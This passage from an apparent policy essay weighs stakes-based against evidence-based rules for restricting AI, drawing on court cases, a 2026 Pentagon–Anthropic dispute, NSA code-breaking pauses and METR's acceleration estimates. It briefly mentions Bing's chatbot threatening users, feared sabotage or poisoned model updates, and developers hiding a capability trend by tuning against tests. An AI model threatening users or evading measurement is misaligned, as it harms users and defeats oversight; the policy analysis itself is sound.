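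Neither kind of floor helps when a real danger gives no warning in time, so supporters of the stakes rule object to waiting for evidence. Haas objected similarly to the police law, arguing that a search is useless if it must wait until an attack is imminent.

In J.L., the judges left open whether police could frisk someone after an unreliable report of a bomb, which suggests a limited exception to the floor. Two reasons to allow the frisk are that the explosion could kill many people and that a frisk takes a minute or two, so a mistake does fairly little harm to an innocent person. The same report would hardly justify a year in prison. Legislators who wanted an exception for AI could similarly let officials stop a training run for a few days on evidence below the floor, and make the order expire unless officials found enough evidence to meet the floor. The law would also have to limit renewals,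 or officials could suspend a developer indefinitely through a series of short orders.

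## Whether a rule based on stakes has a stopping point

Without a minimum probability, officials who follow the stakes rule could justify any restriction by naming a large enough harm. Critics argue that for any probability above zero and any cost of restriction, some size of harm would make the restriction worth its cost, so whoever estimates the harm controls the result.

The objection follows from the rule's own inequality. Solved for the harm instead of the probability, it favours a step up to rung r when

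H > (C_r − C_(r−1)) / ((e_r − e_(r−1)) × p)

As long as the stricter measure averts any additional harm, the right-hand side is a finite number for every p above zero. On the invented ladder, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster justifies suspending training once the harm exceeds $180 quadrillion, or roughly 1,500 years of the world's output. At $10 million a life, close to the values American regulators use, that is the loss of 18 billion people, a little more than twice the number now alive. An official can reach that figure by counting people who have not been born.

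### Arithmetic, evidence and politics

People who make this objection may mean any of three complaints. The logical complaint concerns only the arithmetic. Because nothing in the formula limits H, even honest and well-informed officials could find that a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else they care about. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

The evidential complaint is that people can easily allege a vast harm, and others can hardly ever disprove it. Somebody who predicts that a model will cause $1 billion of fraud has to say who will lose the money, and others can compare the figure with past fraud, but there are no past cases to check a prediction that civilisation will end against. If officials assign a 0.1% chance to any such prediction they can't refute, and value extinction at Posner's $600 trillion, the expected harm is $600 billion, more than three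 times what the ladder requires for a suspension.

The political complaint is that officials may also want a high estimate of the possible harm. A frightening estimate brings them power and money, and it protects them from blame if something goes wrong. If they suspend a developer, few people will ever learn what it would have discovered.

A legislature could answer one of these complaints without answering the others. For example, a maximum value for H would solve the arithmetic problem but would not stop an official from exaggerating p.

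### Communists and Klansmen

American courts once used a rule based on stakes to decide when the government could imprison people for political advocacy. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors relied heavily on what the party's books taught and did not accuse the leaders of planning an uprising.

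Learned Hand heard the appeal three years after his barge opinion. He wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. This is the formula from the barge case, B < P × L, with the restriction on speech as the burden, B. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in Dennis v. United States (1951), and Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's sentence in the leading opinion.

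Vinson then largely dropped the discount for improbability. He reasoned that Congress could act against an attempted revolution even if the revolutionaries were too few or too weak to succeed. If a doomed attempt is enough, the test depends almost entirely on how grave the government's fall would be, however unlikely. Justice Douglas, dissenting, said that the prosecution had shown no acts of sabotage and that American Communists were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but doubted that judges could use such a test, because they would have to forecast world politics.

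Prosecutors later charged more than a hundred less senior party members. They had to drop most of the remaining cases after Yates v. United States (1957), in which the Court overturned 14 convictions and held that the law covered only urging others to act, not teaching a doctrine.

The main problem in Dennis was Hand's estimate of the probability, not the arithmetic. He was an independent judge with nothing to gain, and he didn't think he was acting on a remote possibility. With the Soviet Union blockading Berlin and a disciplined party at home, he found it hard to imagine a more probable danger. He used the formula honestly and carefully, but it gave the defendants no protection, because his estimate reflected the same fear as everyone else's.

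In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Court replaced that test. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence after he told a rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. The justices unanimously overturned the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The test does not consider the size of the feared harm. A state may punish a speaker for urging an armed crowd to attack the building across the street, but not for calling for revolution some day.

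An imminence requirement suits speech because other people can answer a speaker if there is time, so a state that waits usually loses little. In the earlier model of waiting for a warning, q is high for speech. It may not be high for AI research that speeds itself up, and a court would not necessarily treat an order to stop training as a restriction on speech. AI law could more easily borrow the Court's method, which was to ask about facts that a jury can establish and leave out the size of the harm.

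### The one percent doctrine and the vulnerable world

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a meeting in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney added that the question was not about finding a preponderance of evidence.

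Cheney's concern was reasonable. Terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people two months earlier, and a nuclear weapon in a city could kill a hundred times as many. The expected harm easily justified finding and questioning the scientists, which Pakistan did.

But the stakes rule weighs a harm by its probability, while Cheney's version treats a 1% chance as a certainty. On the invented ladder, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion harm is an expected harm of $10 billion, enough to justify an audit. Treating that chance as a certainty raises the expected harm to $1 trillion, enough to justify a suspension. Anyone who follows Cheney's version cannot tell a 1% danger from a 60% one, and has no way to choose between two 1% dangers when preventing one makes the other worse.

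Suskind argues that this way of thinking spread through the administration's foreign policy, including the decision to invade Iraq. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as "a mushroom cloud". The invasion followed in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The doctrine was only partly to blame, because officials also misjudged the evidence and told the public that Iraq certainly had such weapons. Still, the size of the threat made people less willing to question that evidence, and the planners greatly underestimated the war's cost.

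The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends this reasoning to dangers that nobody has identified. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from sand, glass and a microwave oven, for instance, some people would have done so, and cities might not have survived. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

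Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what preventing the "easy nukes" case might take. Everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. If money were the only consideration, the stakes rule would seem to favour it even at a modest probability of a black ball.

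Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. Even if it is true, he treats it as a reason for stronger surveillance and global government that other reasons might outweigh. A government could use such a system to crush opponents, and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow might itself be a catastrophe on the scale of the one he wants to prevent. Building the system is risky even if its builders mean well, because somebody else may later control it. So Bostrom, who has taken reasoning from stakes about as far as it can go, accepts that vast stakes can also count against a restriction.

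### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the US Department of War told Anthropic to let it use the company's AI, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its conditions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The government then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

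Under both statutes, Hegseth had to find in writing that the military could not keep its supply chain secure without excluding the company, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Neither finding includes a minimum probability or size of harm. One statute defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

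The government mainly feared that Claude might fail, or that Anthropic might make it fail, when soldiers were depending on it. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable or alter the model during combat if it thought the military had violated one of its limits. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The concern about reliability isn't trivial, because a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work.

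In August a federal judge in California found almost no evidence for the "adversary" designation. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the military tests each new version first. The government stopped relying on its claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining basis for the designation was that officials no longer trusted the company.

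The judge found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage, wording that resembles the reasonable suspicion police need before stopping someone. She also found signs that officials had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. The Department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Two days later he told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract. The judge wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

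A month later, on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the "any person" designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" because Anthropic admits building limits into Claude, these limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that this refusal is not protected speech. Katsas also wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

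Officials had proof of some fairly small facts, and they went from those facts to exclusion because the stakes were high. For example, one refusal that both sides discussed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice. Going from that incident to wartime sabotage is a large leap, and it seems reasonable mainly because such sabotage would be so harmful.

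The judges' questions at the hearing suggest how far such reasoning could extend. Katsas said he was concerned that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every advanced AI model. If unpredictability and high stakes are enough to justify exclusion, the Department could exclude any AI supplier and would be choosing among them on other grounds. The majority would probably answer that Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had refused the contract term.

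The case is also an imperfect test of the stakes rule, because the government was acting as a customer. The California judge agreed that the Department could buy AI from whomever it chose. The objection that a stakes rule has no stopping point applies more strongly to Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order.

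On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling lets officials punish American businesses for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

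### Unreleased models and code-breaking

Anthropic could read the government's reasons, although it had to sue to get them. The public knows much less about the limits the Trump administration placed on unreleased models in 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines new models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it hidden. He does not identify the models, the legal basis or the evidence.

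Officials may have had good reasons. A model that could break into power stations would justify a delay under either rule, and publishing the details might help attackers. But secrecy would also help an official who wanted to exaggerate a danger, and outsiders can't tell from this account whether officials acted on the strength of the evidence, the size of the possible harm, or no rule at all.

The NSA asked companies to pause some of their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet while testing models they had not yet released, and both told the government. VandeHei writes that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, believed they plausibly could break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. Intelligence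 officials feared that China might steal the work.

The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a Reuters report that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The government tried to control encryption in the 1990s and largely failed.

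Officials relied more on proof here than they did against Anthropic, because the people with the most to lose from a restriction had discovered the danger and reported it themselves. Officials mainly had to guess whether a rival would steal the results. On that question they reasoned from the stakes, since stolen code-breaking methods could expose a great many secrets at once. They also asked only for a pause in one line of research, which burdens a developer far less than suspending all training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions because of its strong interest in encryption.

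Even so, officials described the stakes in two ways on the same day. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. People could therefore quote the NSA's own notice to justify a long pause or the joint statement to justify resuming work.

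In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) accepted that the weaknesses mattered and said they had restricted access to them. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to fix them. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer, unaffected encryption by mid-2027. In the ladder's terms, they dispute the share of harm that a pause would avert, and if that share is near zero, larger stakes don't strengthen the case for one.

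A request also lacks the safeguards of an order. A company can refuse it, but no court reviews it, no statute sets a standard for it, and nobody has announced when this one ends. A company that saw how Hegseth treated Anthropic might wonder how free it is to refuse.

### Making the rule stop

Supporters of the stakes rule can answer the logical objection by putting a ceiling on harm. If the worst outcome is Posner's $600 trillion, a suspension on the invented ladder is never justified when the probability of harm is below 0.03%. Like an evidence floor or the top grade in Alexy's formula, the ceiling gives the rule a stopping point, while leaving officials free to weigh everything beneath it.

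Choosing the ceiling is harder. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would come to $80 quadrillion, and the minimum probability would fall to about one in 440,000. Counting future generations would lower that probability much further. None of these figures is plainly wrong, so setting the ceiling is partly a political decision. A legislature can still make that decision in advance, so that an official who wants a particular suspension can't decide how large the stakes are.

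Officials can answer the evidential complaint by becoming more sceptical as claims grow. Suppose they assign a 1% probability to an unsupported claim of a $1 trillion harm, and 0.001% to an equally unsupported claim of a $100 trillion harm. The larger claim then has an expected harm of $1 billion, against $10 billion for the smaller one, so exaggerating gains the claimant nothing. This is sensible when the claimant has merely raised the figure. It would be a mistake for dangers that spread by themselves, such as epidemics, where the same small accident can lead to ten deaths or ten million.

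Counting abuse of the power to suspend as a cost helps with both the arithmetic and the politics. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a $100 trillion harm, and moving from a deployment restriction to a suspension averts a further $50 billion of expected harm at a further cost of $45 billion. The suspension is barely worthwhile. But suppose using the power to suspend also creates a 1% chance that a government will use it against its critics and do $1 trillion of damage. That adds $10 billion in expected cost, so the suspension is no longer worthwhile.

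If the abuse could be as bad as the original danger, as Bostrom fears a permanent tyranny might be, raising the stakes no longer strengthens either side's case. In the same example, ignoring the ordinary costs, officials should suspend only if the chance of such an abuse is below 0.05%, however large H is. Opponents of regulation can exaggerate the danger of tyranny as easily as officials can exaggerate the danger of AI.

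A necessity requirement is less open to exaggeration by either side, because the size of the harm does not matter if a milder measure would work equally well. The Pentagon could probably have removed Claude from its own systems by ending its contracts. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That might have been a good answer, but the California judge pointed out that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this concern and that ordinary rules seemed to cover subcontractors too. A necessity requirement gives a developer little protection, though, when no milder measure would work equally well.

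If the danger is constant, an expiry date hardly changes the balance between an order's burden and the harm it averts. An order that lasts a month instead of a year imposes about a twelfth of the burden and averts about a twelfth of the harm. The advantage of a short order is that officials have to justify it again after they have had time to investigate. A vague claim that seemed frightening in March may look weak in April if nobody has found evidence for it. Hegseth's announcement, by contrast, ended with "This decision is final".

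Outside review is the most direct check on officials who benefit from their own estimates. The reviewer need not be a court. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic its memorandum first, the company could have explained that it had no access to installed models, and the main argument would have failed within days. But reviewers can check facts more easily than stakes, and they tend to defer when officials say that lives depend on the answer. Hand deferred very little and still reached the result the government wanted. Review therefore works best alongside a ceiling on harm or a necessity requirement, which give the reviewer something to decide besides how serious the danger is.

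### The charge of unlimited delay

Supporters of the stakes rule can make the same objection to a strict evidence rule. An opponent who starts out sceptical enough can call any amount of evidence insufficient, so the rule permits unlimited delay.

Suppose a suspension requires a 75% probability of harm. Officials run independent tests, each three times as likely to give a worrying result if the danger is real as if it isn't, and every result is worrying. If each test takes six months, someone who began at 1% will pass 75% after six tests, or three years, and someone who began at 0.01% will need ten tests, or five years. Someone who began at zero will never get there. Whoever sets the starting probability therefore controls how long the suspension is delayed, much as a rule based on stakes gives control of the restriction to whoever sets the stakes.

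The complaints about evidence and politics have counterparts for a rule based on evidence, because doubt is as easy to produce as alarm. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memorandum that "doubt is our product". Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and several refinery workers soon died of lead poisoning. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that critics had to prove actual harm to the public. Ethyl was still making much the same argument when the EPA ordered reductions in lead in 1973.

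Supporters of the evidence rule can reply that they never asked for conclusive proof, and that officials could have investigated lead on much weaker evidence than a ban required. That is true, but investigation alone did not end the delay, because nobody had said in advance which findings would be enough or when a decision had to follow. A legislature could set a deadline after which a developer loses permission to continue unless it has completed specified tests. Developers would then lose by stalling, but they would also have a strong reason to design tests that find nothing.

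## Whether usable evidence of AI acceleration exists and who holds it

A deadline for tests is useful only if the tests measure something officials need to know. Under the evidence rule, officials need a probability, and under the stakes rule, they also need an estimate of the harm. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI published new evidence on AI acceleration, much of it from inside the AI companies. This evidence helps officials judge whether research is speeding up, but not how much harm would follow.

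### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data. The METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR summary that Mowshowitz quotes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

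METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 between the newer and older rates means Anthropic's models now gain as much in one year as they used to gain in two.

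| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 exists either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does. All the estimates concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Progress on messier work may be slower.

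A rising index does not show that AI caused the rise. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be advancing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR calls the guess very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

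Outsiders cannot check METR's guess because Anthropic removed the reasons for it from the public version, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, so readers learn only that METR found no clear ones. However, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

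An earlier Anthropic report gave the public less information about AI acceleration than its private version contained. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording wasn't false, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold.

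Officials who relied only on public models might not have noticed any acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that those models are consistent with a single jump in ability and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic was using internally and had not released.

### What AI agents can do

METR's other measurement that month covers models that outsiders can use. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with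 checkable answers.

Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who with Narayanan had argued against basing policy on extinction forecasts, was not surprised that models were weak on open-ended tasks. Choosing what to research next is also open-ended, so if people still have to make that choice, they could delay research that AI has otherwise automated.

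OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI in a day, which shows how much they relied on it but not how much faster they got results.

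Even if a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks and agents finished 46% of them instantly, the researcher would still have to do the other 54%, so the job would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and redo their failures. It could also be larger, because agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

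Working backwards from METR's doubling, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff there informally put the figure at about twelve. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate further.

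A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with agents that fail at more than half of the tasks OpenAI gave them. Anthropic's internal models may be far ahead of those agents, or its own agents may do a lot of useful work that people would never have done. Cotra's model may also be too simple, or METR's estimate too high. A regulator would need both companies' data to find out, and neither company has a reason to share data with the other.

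Officials cannot learn the probability or size of a catastrophe from any of this evidence. Suppose two people are 90% sure that AI is speeding up a company's research. One thinks that one such acceleration in a thousand would end in disaster, which puts the probability of disaster at 0.09%, and the other thinks one in four would, which puts it at 22.5%. With $1 trillion at stake, the first could justify an information request on the invented ladder, and the second a training suspension. Because they already agree about the acceleration, more evidence of it would not resolve their disagreement.

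### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats acceleration as a warning sign in itself. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold in the July 2026 version has two conditions. First, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to computing power or other inputs.

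While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors whether it had met the threshold. It first said that it "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, but not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

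Four days before the announcement, Cotra had concluded that METR's observations already met the threshold. The disagreement may come from different baselines. METR compared the new pace with the average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, the same recent progress would give a smaller ratio under the policy.

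If the law had let officials use only observed evidence, their powers at that point would have depended on how large a rise in pace they had to prove. Suppose they needed to show a 5% chance of that rise to request information, 20% to order an audit, 50% to restrict deployment and 75% to order a suspension. These thresholds are invented. Read loosely, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 puts the chance that the true ratio was above 2 at a little under half. If the law had named a doubled pace, officials could have requested information and ordered an audit, but they could not have restricted deployment. If it had named a pace 1.5 times the old one, the same interval would put the chance at about 97%, enough for a suspension. With all developers' models included, the estimate is 1.4, and officials probably could not have shown that either pace was more likely than not.

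So the ratio and index that legislators choose could matter more than the standard of proof. The 97% figure also shows the danger of acting on proof of acceleration alone, because a suspension would have been a drastic response when METR had judged the risk from the company's July models to be low.

Anthropic's policy is right to include expectations, because an index shows a change of pace only after several new models. Safeguards may take months to build, so a company that waits for the index could have the models before it has the safeguards. A forecast about a company's own next models is also much easier to check than the extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, since officials could record it and compare it with the result a few months later.

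The announcement was itself observable. Courts often let one side use the other's statements as evidence against it, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. An AI law could similarly let officials treat a company's own determination as evidence, so they would not have to make the forecast themselves. But companies would have a strong reason never to make such a determination if it led directly to a restriction.

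### Thresholds that outsiders could check

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts to replace each company's private test with minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. The companies' existing thresholds are hard to compare. Google defines its cyberattack threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defines its own by what a model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Anthropic never set a threshold for cyberattacks and dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

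For cyberattacks, the paper estimates the expected harm from each kind of attack over a year:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

It does this for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, then adds up the differences across all kinds of attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $5 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model leads to 2,000 attempts a year and a 3% success rate, the expected harm is $300 million, and the model is responsible for $200 million of it.

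The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each stage works, given that the earlier stages worked. The paper multiplies the additional harm by 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, and by less if only trusted customers can. The multiplier can be above 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards.

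Researchers have some real data to put into this formula. One estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence, at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Tests on a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps, give some idea of what models can do. But the paper uses its own illustrative figures for the success rates, the number of attacks and the effect of restricting access.

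The choice of baseline can change the estimated harm about thirtyfold. If a model made cybercrime 1% worse, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval. It would be $166 million if the baseline were the $16.6 billion of losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024. The paper treats reported losses as a lower bound and warns that a threshold based on them alone would substantially understate the harm. Officials could use such an estimate to decide whether a model needs an audit, but they would struggle to defend it in court as the reason for a suspension.

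The same method does not yet produce a number for biological weapons, because there is too little evidence. Criminals attack computers constantly and leave a record of attempts, successes and losses, but biological attacks are rare. Applying the formula still helps identify which evidence is missing. Koessler and colleagues had the same difficulty with risk thresholds in general.

The paper leaves harm out of its test for automated AI research because faster research could contribute to many dangers, including loss of control over AI and the concentration of power in a few hands. No single chain of events leads from the research to the damage, so there is nothing to put into the formula. The test looks at the observed rate of progress instead, in three steps:

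1. Choose a way to quantify AI progress.
2. Establish the baseline trend in the rate of progress.
3. Determine whether a new model breaks that trend.

Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year, and new models usually score within 2 points of the trend line. A model released three months after the last one should score about 2.5 points higher. If it scores 7 points higher, it is well outside the usual scatter and breaks the trend. One such model could be luck, but three in a row would be hard to explain that way.

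METR's assessment of Anthropic followed much the same steps, and it shows that people could disagree about whether to use Anthropic's index or one that includes every developer, and about whether to count unreleased models. A company could also make a break harder to detect by delaying its strongest models or training less for the chosen tests. The three steps alone would not show whether AI caused the acceleration. METR needed confidential records to judge that.

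The procedure suits the evidence rule much better than the stakes rule, because it gives officials a fact they can try to prove but no estimate of how large the harm could be.

### How the demand for evidence can keep evidence scarce

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will neglect some dangers if they act only on existing evidence. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, which helps explain why there is better evidence about coding tasks than about loss of control.

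A good safety record can mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. An AI company might similarly automate more of its research every month without an accident, but that record would be weak evidence about the safety of its next, more capable system.

Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers, who produce the evidence, are wealthier than most people and come disproportionately from a few countries and groups. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Companies that regulation would affect also employ or fund many of the researchers. These factors could lead researchers to notice AI's benefits sooner than its harms.

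The fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry had before it. Casper and colleagues print quotations from those campaigns beside a recent one about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. Guessing is difficult because all the quotations describe the science as too uncertain to justify action.

That similarity is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the doubts about AI are wrong, because people with honest doubts would ask for more evidence in much the same words. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded from a large body of research that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, whereas the evidence that automated AI research will cause a catastrophe is weak or missing.

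Companies can also have reasons to exaggerate. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating, and lawyers often advise companies to warn investors of every conceivable risk. METR thought Anthropic's public statement in August erred on the low side, but officials can't assume that every company will err in that direction.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, most of which would create evidence or make it easier to get. Governments could, for example, protect whistleblowers and require developers to register models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the models. These are mostly process rules, which govern how companies examine and record what they do rather than what they may build. Written records can also make companies more careful, because people who sue them can ask a court for the records. Casper and colleagues find that Brazil,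 Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do substantially more to pursue these goals.

Many of their opponents would accept such rules. One article they criticise, by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, calls for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. It also recommends a registry and incident reporting, but gives regulators no particular role. The two sides disagree more about how much a government may do before it has evidence than about whether to collect it.

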